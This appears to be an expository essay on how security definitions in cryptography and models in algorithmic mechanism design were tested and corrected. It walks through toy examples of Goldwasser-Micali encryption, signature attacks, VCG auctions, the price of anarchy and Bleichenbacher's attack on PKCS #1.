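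No deterministic scheme can meet either requirement, so the sender has to use randomness. Communications of the ACM quotes Rivest as saying that this surprised many people. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver picks two primes and publishes their product N, along with a number y that is not a square modulo either prime (no square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by that prime). The sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N. To send 0, she transmits the remainder when r² is divided by N, and to send 1, she transmits the remainder when y × r² is divided by N.

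With N = 77, the receiver can use y = 6. If the sender picks r = 10, the bit 0 becomes 23, as above, and the bit 1 becomes 61, the remainder when 600 is divided by 77. The receiver knows that 7 divides 77, so she looks at remainders on division by 7, where the non-zero squares are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves 2, a square, so the bit is 0, while dividing 61 by 7 leaves 5, which isn't a square, so the bit is 1. If the sender had picked r = 2, the two encryptions would have been 4 and 24. Even with an N this small, 15 different numbers encrypt 0 and another 15 encrypt 1, so encrypting "no" oneself and comparing the result with someone else's message no longer shows whether they sent "no".

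An eavesdropper who doesn't know the primes has to tell squares from non-squares modulo N, and no published method for ordinary computers does this in polynomial time. A quick test identifies numbers that are squares modulo only one of the primes, so y must be a non-square modulo both. The two sets of encryptions have no number in common, so an adversary with unlimited time could always tell them apart, but an efficient adversary should not be able to.

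The security proof is a reduction. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111. We run it many times on fresh encryptions of 000, 100, 110 and 111, and it outputs 1 in 40%, 42%, 55% and 58% of the runs, respectively. The total difference is 18 percentage points over three steps, so at least one step must account for 6 or more. The largest jump, 13 points, is from 100 to 110, where only the second bit changes. To test whether a number q is a square, we encrypt a 1 and a 0 ourselves, put q between them, and give all three to the adversary. It outputs 1 more often if q is a non-square, so its answer is a weak clue to whether q is a square.

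One output from the adversary is only weak evidence of whether q is a square, but we can collect more. Multiplying q by a random square gives a new random number that is a square exactly when q is. We can therefore run the adversary on a thousand such numbers and see whether it outputs 1 about 42% or about 55% of the time. A successful adversary would thus give us a reliable test for squares modulo N.

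This multiplication trick also closes the gap that ruined the knapsack schemes, at least for a given N. Goldwasser and Micali proved that telling squares from non-squares modulo N is either hard for nearly all the relevant numbers or easy for all of them, so there can't be a few hard cases among many easy ones. They still had to assume that the problem is hard for typical values of N. Goldwasser describes such proofs as a double-edged sword, because either users have a secure system or mathematicians get a fast solution to a famous problem.

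The scheme makes messages much longer because it encrypts each bit as a number as long as N. With an N of 2,048 bits, a text of 1,000 characters grows from about a kilobyte to about two megabytes. Joye and Libert, in *Efficient Cryptosystems From 2k-th Power Residue Symbols*, call the scheme simple and elegant but "quite wasteful in bandwidth". The definition did not require this inefficiency, and later designers could meet it with more efficient schemes. The definition took a while to catch on, and Goldreich recalls that for a couple of years other researchers did not understand the work.

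### Three definitions that turned out to agree

In 1982 Andrew Yao proposed a different definition, taken from information theory. In it, Alice has a long series of messages and wants to send Bob just enough bits for him to reconstruct them all efficiently. Yao called an encryption scheme secure if giving Bob the encrypted messages doesn't reduce the average number of bits he needs.

Cryptographers now had three definitions, and people had proved protocols secure under only one of them, so it mattered whether the definitions agreed. Goldwasser and Micali had shown that indistinguishability implies semantic security. Sloan, working with Micali, found that the three definitions as originally published were not equivalent, but that the differences came from minor technical choices. Once he adjusted these, any scheme that met one definition met all three. Micali, Charles Rackoff and Sloan published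 the result in 1988.

Sloan took this as evidence that cryptographers had found the right definition. It is good evidence that the three definitions capture one natural idea. They start from a guessing game, Shannon's notion of secrecy and the number of bits needed to send a message, yet all pick out the same set of schemes, so that set probably doesn't depend on how the definition is formulated. The equivalence is also useful in practice, because a designer can prove a scheme secure with the game, which is convenient, and then promise users semantic security, which is what they want.

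The agreement among the three definitions is much weaker evidence that the idea covers every threat. All three concerned an adversary who only listens, so they could agree perfectly and still leave out one who alters messages or injects new ones. Sloan said explicitly that his adversary could do neither.

Sloan's work also exposed a smaller omission. In a public directory, Bob's encryption key is available before Alice chooses her message, so her message may depend on it. The definitions therefore cover only messages that someone can compute efficiently from the public key. They don't cover an encryption of Bob's secret key, which he may produce by accident if he encrypts his whole hard disk. If he uses Goldwasser and Micali's scheme to do this, their proof no longer applies.

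### The signature paradox

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message, but anyone can check. In the simplest scheme based on Rabin's squaring function, the signature on a message m is a number whose square leaves remainder m when divided by N. By the argument above, anyone who could forge signatures on random messages could factor N, so the scheme appears to have a proof of security.

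Now suppose the adversary can choose a message and have it signed, as a notary's client can. She can then follow the steps of the security proof, with the real signer in place of the imaginary forger. She picks 10, squares it modulo 77 to get 23, and asks for a signature on 23. The signer, who doesn't know that she started from 10, returns 45, another square root of 23. She subtracts 10 from 45 and finds that the difference, 35, shares the factor 7 with 77. Once she knows the factors of 77, she can sign any message.

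This looked like a general obstacle. A constructive proof of security turns any forger into a method for solving the hard problem. But the signer also produces signatures, so an adversary who can get messages signed should be able to use the signer in place of a forger and solve the problem too. Any improvement to the proof of security against passive adversaries would then also improve the attack available to active ones. Goldreich reports that researchers therefore considered signatures that provably withstand such chosen-message attacks impossible, or at least "paradoxical".

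In 1984 Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest produced a signature scheme designed to resist an adversary that can have messages of its choice signed, picking each after seeing the earlier signatures. The adversary succeeds if it can forge a signature on even one new message, however meaningless. They designed the scheme so that a forgery would be different in kind from anything the signer supplies.

A simplified version with N = 77 illustrates the idea. To sign a single bit, the signer uses a random number R that she has not used before, say 23. Her signature on the bit 0 is a number whose square leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77, such as 67. Her signature on the bit 1 is a number for which four times the square leaves the same remainder, such as 16. Anyone who has both signatures can factor N, because 67 and 2 × 16 = 32 are both square roots of 23 modulo 77, and their difference, 35, shares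 the factor 7 with 77. The signer never signs twice with the same R, so she never gives out both. A forger who wants to change her 0 into a 1 has to produce the signature she withheld.

The reduction works because someone who can't factor N can still imitate the signer by choosing the signature first and then computing R. To sign 0, he picks 67 and gets R = 23. To sign 1, he picks 16 and also gets 23. He can produce either signature but can't find both for the same R, so if a forger supplies the missing one, he can use the pair to factor N. The signer's own signatures don't help him do this, so the supposed paradox disappears. The full scheme uses a tree of such signatures to authenticate each new R, starting from one published value. Goldwasser notes a later, more general result that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do.

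### An adversary who can have messages decrypted

The definitions of secure encryption still covered only eavesdroppers, so a scheme could meet them and still allow tampering. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, anyone can flip an encrypted bit without reading it. Suppose the modulus is 77 and the encrypted bit is 23, which stands for 0. Multiplying 23 by 6 gives 138, which leaves a remainder of 61 when divided by 77, and 61 stands for 1. An adversary could use this to reverse an encrypted vote.

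She can also read the message if the receiver will decrypt other messages for her. She multiplies 23 by the square 4 to get 92, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77, and 15 encrypts the same bit as 23. She sends 15 to the receiver, learns that it decrypts to 0, and knows that 23 does too. A scheme can therefore satisfy all three of the equivalent definitions and still fail completely against an attacker who can get decryptions of messages that look unrelated.

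Goldwasser and Micali knew about this kind of threat. Their 1984 paper describes its adversary as a "passive line-tapper", says that listening is only the most obvious attack, and cites their own work with Po Tong on resisting adversaries who can have messages decrypted. But for most of the 1980s, the field lacked a general definition of security against such adversaries and a scheme that provably met it.

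Moni Naor and Moti Yung gave the first such definition and scheme in 1990. Their adversary could have encrypted messages decrypted until it received the one it wanted to read, much like someone who uses a colleague's computer during lunch. The sender encrypts each message under two of the receiver's public keys and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both encryptions contain the same message. In the security proof, someone who lacks one of the two decryption keys can still answer decryption requests with the other. The zero-knowledge proof stops the adversary from detecting this by submitting encryptions of two different messages.

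In 1991 Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary continue to request decryptions of anything except the target ciphertext, even after seeing it. The multiplication by 4 violates this definition. The same year, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor defined non-malleability, which requires that nobody can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning. Reversing the vote violates that requirement. In 1998 Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent when the adversary has full access to decryption, which gave cryptographers a second case of agreement between definitions, this time with a much stronger adversary.

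The early schemes were far too slow to use, mainly because of the proofs attached to each ciphertext. In 1998, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical scheme with a proof of security. That same year, an attack on web encryption showed that the threat was real.

### The random oracle model

Many designers had not waited for security proofs. In 1993 Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed proving fast schemes secure in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a perfectly random function.

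Rabin's signatures show what the model adds. Suppose the signer first applies a hash function to the message and then finds a square root of the hash. The attack with 10 and 23 stops working, because the adversary would need a message whose hash is 23, and a good hash function makes that hard to find. To turn this into a proof, imagine someone who can't factor N on his own and has to answer all the forger's questions. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, this person secretly picks a number, squares it, and gives the remainder as the hash. If the forger later wants that message signed, this person already has a root. If the forger signs a message without help, half the time the forger's root will differ from this person's in a way that lets him factor N.

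The proof depends on his freedom to make up hash values as he goes along. This is valid for a truly random function, because one random value is as good as another. But a real hash function is a fixed, published program, so nobody can choose its outputs. The model therefore covers attacks that use only the hash function's inputs and outputs, and misses attacks that use its code.

The artificial schemes that Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi built in 1998 show that this difference can be fatal. Start with a signature scheme that is secure in the model and add a strange rule. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a computer program and runs it with the message itself as input. If the output equals the hash of the message, she publishes her secret key. If the hash is a random function with 256-bit values, a program written in advance has one chance in 2^256 of predicting the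 right value, so the rule is harmless and the scheme keeps its proof. With any real hash function, the adversary submits the function's own code as the message. The program computes the hash correctly, and the signer gives away her key. (The full construction needs a further device so that the signer doesn't have to run programs of unlimited length.)

A better hash function would not fix this, because the attack works on every function that a program can compute. But the result doesn't help designers tell which ordinary schemes are at risk. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi found the gap solely by proving a theorem, and theirs is the only correction in this history that led most practitioners to change nothing.

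### Signs of a useful or misleading definition

The table counts the years from each definition or scheme to the work that exposed or repaired its main fault.

| Basis for security | What it left out | Correction | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way trapdoor functions, 1976 | Guessable messages and partial information | Semantic security, 1982 | 6 |
| NP-complete problems, as in the knapsack scheme, 1978 | Typical cases, and the structure of the disguised lists | Shamir's attack, 1982 | 4 |
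| Signatures proved secure against passive forgers, 1979 | Adversaries who can get messages signed | Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1984 | 5 |
| Semantic security, 1982 | Adversaries who can get messages decrypted | Naor and Yung, 1990; Rackoff and Simon, 1991; a practical scheme, 1998 | 8, 9 and 16 |
| Random oracle model, 1993 | The hash function's published code | Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998 | 5 |

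All of these definitions were incomplete, so incompleteness doesn't separate the useful ones from the misleading ones. Semantic security took the longest to be corrected, yet it was the most useful. It helped that Goldwasser and Micali had specified the adversary separately from the goal, so later researchers could keep the guessing game, let the adversary ask for decryptions, and reuse much of the theory. NP-hardness couldn't be adapted this way, because complexity theorists had developed it for another purpose and it didn't refer to an adversary, a message or a randomly chosen key.

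A misleading formalization also tended to come with a true theorem about a problem slightly different from the attacker's. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, but Shamir had to solve only disguised easy lists to break the knapsack scheme. Rabin's proof covered messages that were random numbers, not sentences. Anyone could have noticed the mismatch by asking whether the attacker has to solve the problem in the theorem. Several people did ask, including Lempel and Shamir, who raised such doubts about NP-complete problems in 1979, three years before Shamir broke the scheme.

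Semantic security also ruled out every deterministic scheme, including RSA in its original form. This was unwelcome news for designers, but the test with "yes" and "no" showed that the exclusion was justified. A definition that every existing scheme satisfies may only describe current practice. Excluding some of them can therefore be a good sign, though one that is easier to interpret in hindsight, because a badly chosen definition can also exclude good schemes.

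The equivalence of the definitions suggested that the idea they shared was sound, but it did not show what they all left out. To find that, someone had to consider that receivers routinely decrypt, and signers routinely sign, messages that strangers send them.

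## The early models of algorithmic mechanism design

The early models of algorithmic mechanism design described people who misreport when it benefits them, or who take the fastest road. The theorists had no attackers to expose the flaws in these models, as cryptographers did, so a model could omit something important for decades without anything going visibly wrong.

### Scheduling on selfish machines

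Nisan and Ronen chose scheduling because they wanted a problem that economists' standard methods could not solve. The designer must divide a list of tasks among several computers with different owners. The machines differ in which tasks they do quickly, and only a machine's owner knows how long it needs for each task. The designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each owner cares only about the payment minus the time the machine spends working, with time and money measured in the same units.

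If the owners told the truth, this would be an ordinary computing problem. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one within a factor of 2 of the best. Nisan and Ronen asked how much worse the schedule must be when the designer also has to give the owners a reason to tell the truth.

They proposed a mechanism called MinWork, which gives each task to the machine that declares the lowest time and pays it the second-lowest declared time. This is a separate second-price auction for each task, with sellers in place of buyers. Suppose a machine needs 3 minutes for a task and its rivals declare 5 and 8. If it declares 3, it gets the task, receives 5 and gains 2. As in the phone auction, a machine always does best by declaring its true time, because its declaration affects whether it gets the task but not how much it receives.

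MinWork minimizes total work, but it can assign all of it to one machine. Suppose there are n machines and n tasks, and each task takes 1 hour on every machine except one, which needs only 0.99 hours. MinWork gives that machine every task, so the job takes 0.99n hours, or 99 hours with 100 machines, although the machines could have finished in 1 hour by taking one task each. MinWork never takes more than n times as long as the fastest schedule, because its finishing time is at most its total work, and any other schedule has at least that much work to divide among n machines.

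Spreading out the tasks cannot fully fix this, because Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2, even with two machines. In effect, a truthful mechanism offers each machine a payment for every possible set of tasks. These payments depend only on what the other machines declare, and each machine must receive the set that gains it the most, or it could do better by misreporting.

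Suppose machines A and B face four tasks that take either of them 1 hour, and the mechanism gives them two each. Now let A's times fall to 0.01 hours on its own two tasks and rise to 1.01 hours on B's. The prices offered to A stay the same, because B's declaration has not changed. A's current set now takes it 1.98 hours less, a larger saving than for any other set, so A must keep exactly the same tasks. B therefore still works for 2 hours. If A took over one of B's tasks, both machines would finish within 1.03 hours. Shrinking both the 0.01 hours and the matching 0.01-hour increase brings the ratio of these finishing times arbitrarily close to 2, and similar arguments cover the other ways of dividing the tasks.

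Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could beat MinWork's ratio of n, but they could prove this only for two restricted families of mechanisms. Other theorists raised the general lower bound from 2 to 2.41 and then 2.61, where it stayed for over a decade, and later to 2.75 and 3. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) calls the conjecture perhaps the most famous problem in the field and contains the first lower bound that grows with the number of machines, 1 + √(n − 1). For ten machines this bound is 4, compared with the conjectured 10. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full bound of n in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

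Their proof uses instances in which each task has only two machines that can do it in a reasonable time. For any truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio, they find an instance where one central machine shares a different task with each of the others. Each of the others needs about an hour for its shared task, so together they could finish in about an hour, but the mechanism gives all n − 1 tasks to the central machine, which needs about n − 1 hours for them. Adding an hour-long task that only the central machine can do brings its total to about n hours, while the best schedule still takes about one.

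The theorem holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time, so the loss comes entirely from requiring honesty. Randomization reduces the loss, but only by about half. Wang, Xu and Zhang proved in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) that no randomized mechanism can achieve a ratio below (n + 1)/2, even if honesty only has to be each machine's best strategy on average. A known mechanism achieves (n + 5)/2, so the best possible ratio for 100 machines is between 50.5 and 52.5.

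This result has no obvious practical use for the owner of 100 machines. The theorem assumes that the mechanism knows only what the machines declare, and Nisan and Ronen pointed out in their original paper that this is often untrue of computers. A mechanism that pays after the work is done can base its payments on how long the work took. They designed one that reimburses each machine for its actual working time and then subtracts the finishing time of the whole schedule. Each machine's net payoff is then highest when the whole schedule finishes as early as possible, which is also the designer's goal.

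In their example, one machine needs 10, 30 and 45 minutes for three tasks, and the other needs 100, 60 and 100. In the best schedule the first machine does the first and third tasks, the second does the remaining one, and everything is finished after 60 minutes. If the first machine tries to escape the third task by declaring 200 minutes for it, the mechanism gives that task to the second machine. The schedule now takes 100 minutes, and the first machine ends up 40 worse off than if it had been honest. (A further payment that doesn't depend on its own report can ensure that an honest machine never loses by taking part.)

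Given enough computing time, this mechanism finds the best schedule, so letting the designer observe the work lowers the ratio from n to 1. The ratio also falls to 1 if the machines differ only in speed, meaning that a machine twice as fast as another on one task is twice as fast on all of them. The advice to monitor the machines, which a practical reader could take from the theorem, was already in the 1999 paper. The follow-up work that Christodoulou and colleagues survey is more theorems, about coin tosses, divisible tasks and restricted kinds of input. On this evidence, two decades of work on the conjecture informed theory far more than practice.

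### Approximate optima and honest bids

MinWork belongs to a family of mechanisms called VCG, after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. In an auction of several items, a VCG mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total declared value. It charges each winner the amount by which her presence reduces the value that the other bidders receive. A bidder's gain then equals her own true value for the outcome plus the others' declared values, minus an amount she can't influence. She therefore does best when that sum is as high as possible, and if she bids honestly, the mechanism chooses the allocation that maximizes it.

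This reasoning fails if the mechanism doesn't find the highest total. When bidders want combinations of items, finding it is NP-hard, so a designer might use a fast approximate method and keep the VCG payments. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show how this can fail with three bidders, each of whom wants only one particular item or combination.

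| Bidder | Wants | True value | Value per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | item A | $10 | $10 |
| Green | items A and B together | $19 | $9.50 |
| Blue | item B | $8 | $8 |

The approximate method ranks the bids by amount per item, highest first, and accepts each bid that doesn't clash with one already accepted. If everyone bids honestly, Red gets A and Blue gets B, for a total of $18. The best allocation would have given both items to Green, for $19. Without Red, the method would have accepted Green's bid, so Red's presence reduces the others' value from $19 to Blue's $8. Red has to pay the difference, $11, for an item worth $10 to him. If he bids $9 instead, Green ranks first, and Red gets nothing and pays nothing.

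Red's lie also raises the total from $18 to $19. Nisan and Ronen (2011) observe in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that, under such a mechanism, a lie benefits the bidder only if it helps the algorithm find a better outcome. Such a lie would be harmless if only one well-informed bidder told it. But when all bidders adjust their bids based on guesses about the others' bids, the result is hard to predict and may be much worse than if everyone had bid honestly.

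A cleverer approximation doesn't remove the problem. Nisan and Ronen proved that if a VCG-based auction uses anything short of the optimum and still keeps bidders honest, it must sometimes withhold an item from the only person who wants it. For example, an auctioneer could sell everything as a single lot to the highest bidder. The best such allocation is easy to find, and bidders have no reason to lie. But if only Red and Blue bid, Red gets both items, although only Blue has any use for B.

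Lehmann and colleagues kept the approximate method and changed the payments. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Red would have won with anything above $9.50, so he pays $9.50, while Blue would have won with any bid and pays nothing. Bidding honestly is best for the same reason as in a second-price auction. The argument requires that raising a bid, or asking for fewer items, never turns a winner into a loser, and the list method meets this condition.

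If the auctioneer ranks bids by the amount divided by the square root of the number of items in the bid, the total value is always within a factor of √k of the best possible, where k is the number of items on sale. In the example, this ranking puts Green first and finds the optimum. With 100 items the guarantee is only a factor of 10, but no polynomial-time method can do substantially better in the worst case unless some widely believed conjectures are false. Experiments on one kind of random bids gave much better results than the guarantee.

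This solution works only for bidders who want one particular set of items and nothing else. Lehmann and colleagues defend this assumption with a report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand nearly fit it, because they typically wanted all the locations in one area. But many bidders would accept several alternatives, and the proof doesn't hold for them.

Nisan and Ronen's own response was to give bidders a second chance. Each bidder submits a valuation and a procedure that generates other inputs for the algorithm to try, and the mechanism keeps the best result it finds. Red could declare his true $10 and suggest that the algorithm also try $9. A bidder who knows of a profitable lie can have the mechanism test it while reporting honestly. This is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness, since it covers only the lies that bidders know about.

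Other researchers proposed making profitable lies hard to compute. Nisan and Ronen objected that, as far as they knew, such lies were hard to find only in the worst case and might be easy to find in typical cases. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme had failed for much the same reason. Vorobeychik and Engel's *Average-case analysis of VCG with approximate resource allocation algorithms* instead uses the algorithm's average performance to estimate how much a bidder could gain by lying. If the gain is only a few cents, an auctioneer might reasonably tolerate it.

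With each of these responses, the designer gives something up, and theorists have tried to prove that this is unavoidable. *VC v. VCG* (2009) contains some of the first results showing that, for certain combinatorial auctions, requiring both honesty and polynomial running time forces a worse approximation than requiring either alone. This limit differs in kind from the one in the scheduling theorem, which did not depend on computing time.

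### The price of anarchy

A mechanism needs someone with the authority to set rules and collect payments. On road networks and the early Internet, often nobody had that authority. Elias Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio now called the price of anarchy to measure how much worse the outcome can be without it, much as an approximation ratio measures how much worse a solution can be when computing power is limited.

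Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, works through the simplest case. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another, and there are two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the fraction of the traffic that uses it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so everyone chooses it, and everyone spends an hour on the trip. If a planner sends a fraction x down the second road, the average time is

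x · x + (1 − x) · 1.

This is smallest when x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Half the drivers now take 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, so nobody is worse off. But each driver on the slow road would gain by switching, so a planner has to enforce the split.

The commuters with the instant link between their two routes also had a ratio of 4/3. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that no network of any size or layout has a higher ratio, as long as the time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, ax + b with a and b not negative. The theorem is surprising because the worst possible ratio does not grow with the size of the network, and two roads are enough to reach it.

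The result depends on travel times being linear. Suppose the second road instead takes x^10 hours, so there is little delay until it is almost full. Selfish drivers still all use it and take an hour. A planner who diverts about 21% of them to the first road cuts the average to 0.285 hours, which makes the ratio about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that selfish traffic in such networks never takes more total time than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. The proof is short when each road runs directly from start to finish. At equilibrium every road in use takes the same time, L, and every other road takes at least L, or drivers would switch. With r units of traffic, the total time is rL. Now let a planner route 2r units. The roads where the planner puts less traffic than the selfish drivers did carry less than r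 units in total. At least r units must therefore travel on roads that are at least as busy as before, where the trip takes at least L, so the planner's total time is also at least rL.

The result implies that, in a standard model of queues on a communication link, selfish traffic on a network with doubled capacity does at least as well as perfectly planned traffic on the original network. An engineer who can buy cables but can't control the routing therefore knows that doubling the capacity is enough to make up for the lack of control. Doubling may be more than a given network needs, since the guarantee covers even the worst network.

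The measure also lets designers compare remedies. If each driver on the second road pays a toll of x, equal to the delay she imposes on others, her combined cost is 2x and the traffic splits evenly, as the planner wanted. Deliberate delays can also help, even though they waste time and tolls do not. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that for networks of two parallel links with linear costs, well-chosen delays reduce the ratio from 4/3 to just under 1.192, even when the added delays are counted.

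Roughgarden and Tardos called two of their assumptions unrealistic: that drivers know travel times exactly, and that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. They studied what happens when either one fails. Dropping the second can raise the ratio substantially, to as much as 2.5 for linear travel times when there are only a few users, each sending the same amount of traffic along a single route.

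### Equilibria that nobody can compute

A price of anarchy is informative only if people reach an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, provided the players may choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each move with equal probability. Nash's proof gave no efficient way to find an equilibrium, and no one found such a method in the following half century.

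In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou explain why finding a Nash equilibrium appears to be hard. They could not use NP-completeness, because NP-complete problems get their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. They used a class called PPAD, whose problems resemble a search through a maze. Every room has at most one way in and one way out, and the search starts in a room with a way out but no way in. The path from there must reach a dead end, because the maze is finite and the path can't loop back on itself. But if rooms have 100-bit labels, the path may pass through more rooms than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such maze.

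The three proved that anyone who could efficiently find even a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium in every game could solve all of these mazes. Their proof covered games with three or more players, and other researchers soon extended it to two. MIT News reported that, for some games, all the world's computers could not find the equilibrium in the lifetime of the universe. This goes further than the proof, which shows that finding equilibria is hard if the mazes are as hard as they look.

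Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do, so the result also casts doubt on those predictions. If a computer can't find a market's equilibrium, it is unclear how the traders would. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) traces this kind of criticism back at least to Michael Rabin, and concludes that when people have limited reasoning ability, an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if someone can compute it with reasonable effort.

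*Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the result in the same magazine, relays the objection that a game constructed to defeat an algorithm is unlikely to occur in real life. Researchers have found efficient methods for many restricted kinds of game and for games drawn at random, though the results for random games may depend on how the games are drawn. Other algorithms work well on large collections of test games. The objection is fair, but an economist who wants to predict a market from its equilibrium now has a reason to check that the market is a kind of game whose equilibrium can be found efficiently.

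The equilibrium in Roughgarden and Tardos's traffic model can be computed efficiently, because it is also the solution of an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Economists had known since the 1950s that the two were equivalent. Participants in a truthful mechanism don't need to find an equilibrium, because honesty is their best strategy whatever the others do.

Roughgarden also suggests an alternative prediction for games in general, the correlated equilibrium, in which players act on signals that nobody gains by ignoring. For example, when two drivers meet at a traffic light, the one with the red light stops because the other is about to go, and the one with the green light goes because the other is about to stop. Computers can find correlated equilibria efficiently when given the full table of payoffs.

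### Worst cases and averages

The objection to artificial games is part of a longer argument over whether to design mechanisms for the average case, which is called the Bayesian approach, or for the worst case. Economists complain that worst-case analysis ranks mechanisms by how they perform in very unlikely cases. Scheduling is a good example. If every machine's time for every task is drawn independently from the same distribution, each machine is equally likely to be the fastest at any given task. With 1,000 machines and 1,000 tasks, the busiest machine under MinWork will usually get five or six tasks, but the worst-case analysis is about the case where one machine gets all 1,000.

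Computer scientists had met the problem in their own field. When a computer's fast memory is full, it has to discard something to make room. In practice, discarding whatever has gone unused longest works better than discarding whatever arrived first. Yet the usual worst-case ratio is the same for both rules and gets worse as the memory gets larger. Roughgarden calls the ratio's prediction "absurdly pessimistic".

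Computer scientists reply that a guarantee which assumes nothing about the data still holds when the distribution the economist assumed is wrong. The same argument applies to the seller who picks a price at random. Roughgarden describes the lack of a data model as both a feature and a bug, because it also leaves the analyst with no way to describe realistic inputs.

Optimal auctions show how much a Bayesian designer may have to know. Suppose a seller believes that Ann's value for a painting is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and Ben's anything from $0 to $200. The economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 which auction earns the most on average. Here, the seller doubles each bid, subtracts the top of that bidder's range, and sells to whoever has the higher score, if it is positive. If Ann bids $80 and Ben bids $120, their scores are 60 and 40. Ann wins and pays $70, the lowest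 bid that would have matched Ben's score. The rule makes sense on average because it pushes Ben to compete harder, but it would be hard to justify to Ben, who bid more, and how well it works depends on how accurate the seller's beliefs are.

Jason Hartline and Roughgarden asked in 2009 how much revenue a seller loses by using a simpler auction. They used the economists' distributions to define the best possible average revenue, and the computer scientists' approximation ratio to compare simple auctions with it. In a second-price auction with a separate minimum price for each bidder, here $50 for Ann and $100 for Ben, the seller earns at least half the optimum on average, under a standard condition on the distributions. With a single minimum price for everyone, the seller still earns at least a quarter. These are again worst-case ratios, but the worst case is now over distributions, so a single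 unusual set of bids no longer determines them.

An earlier theorem by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer fitted this programme well. If a seller faces one bidder whose value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, her best price is $50, which earns $25 on average. If she knows nothing about the distribution but finds a second bidder of the same kind, a plain second-price auction earns her the lower of the two values, which averages $33.33. Bulow and Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under similar conditions, one more bidder is always worth at least as much as knowing the distribution and designing the best auction for it. Like Roughgarden and Tardos's theorem about doubled traffic, this result shows how much of some resource makes up for a lack of control. Researchers have since combined the two ideas to design auctions that work well even when the seller doesn't know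 the distribution.

The same combination has also led to a more encouraging result for scheduling. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a mechanism by Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg that, given the distribution, comes within a factor of 2 of the best truthful mechanism. This is a more modest benchmark than the earlier one, the best schedule, but arguably a fairer one, because a designer who needs truthful reports cannot guarantee the best schedule.

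### Useful, misleading and fertile models

The price of anarchy is arguably the most useful of these models in its original form. It addresses a question that an engineer might ask, and its main theorems show which features of a network matter, namely how steeply delays rise with traffic and how much spare capacity there is. The work on approximate auctions also became useful once theorists began to design the algorithm and the payments together, instead of adding payments to an existing algorithm. The simple auctions that Hartline and Roughgarden studied were already familiar, and the theory gave sellers a reason to trust these auctions.

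Some people used VCG with an approximate algorithm and wrongly assumed that it would keep its guarantee. The mistake resembles the one behind the knapsack codes, but it did little lasting harm because Nisan and Ronen warned of it in the paper that founded the field. Economists make a similar mistake when they treat Nash equilibrium as a prediction for games in which nobody could find it. They can use the hardness theorem to judge when to doubt that prediction, but not to work out what people will do instead.

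The scheduling problem mainly led to more research. The paper that introduced it has 737 citations in the Scopus database, and the problem gave theorists a precise measure of how much performance is lost by requiring truthfulness, along with a conjecture that occupied them for 24 years. When Nisan won a prize in 2016, Dick and Ken asked how much impact lower bounds can have in the real world. The scheduling lower bounds seem to have had very little so far, because anyone who runs real machines can watch them work.

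## How the theories fared in deployed protocols and real auctions

The engineers who secured the early web ignored a danger that theorists had already described, and Google adopted an auction that economists did not explain until five years later. But theorists helped design the latest version of the web's encryption protocol and an auction of television channels that began in 2016.

### A million questions to a web server

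In the 1990s, a browser opened a secure connection by choosing a random secret, encrypting it with the server's RSA key and sending it. Under the PKCS #1 standard, the browser encrypted two fixed bytes, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and the secret. The random bytes stopped an eavesdropper from identifying the message by encrypting likely guesses and comparing the results. If the decrypted message did not have this format, the server returned an error message.

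Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that that error message was enough to break the encryption. RSA encrypts a message by raising it to a public power and taking the remainder after dividing by N. Multiplying an encrypted message by an encrypted 5 therefore gives an encryption of five times the message.

Suppose N is 1,003 and the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299. An attacker who intercepts a valid message knows it lies in that range. She multiplies it by 5 without decrypting it, and the server accepts the result. Five times the message must then leave a remainder from 200 to 299 when divided by 1,003, so the message is between 241 and 260. If the server also accepts the message multiplied by 9, only 246 to 256 remain. With a real 1,024-bit key, a random number has the right format about once in 360,000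 tries, and the attack takes roughly a million messages.

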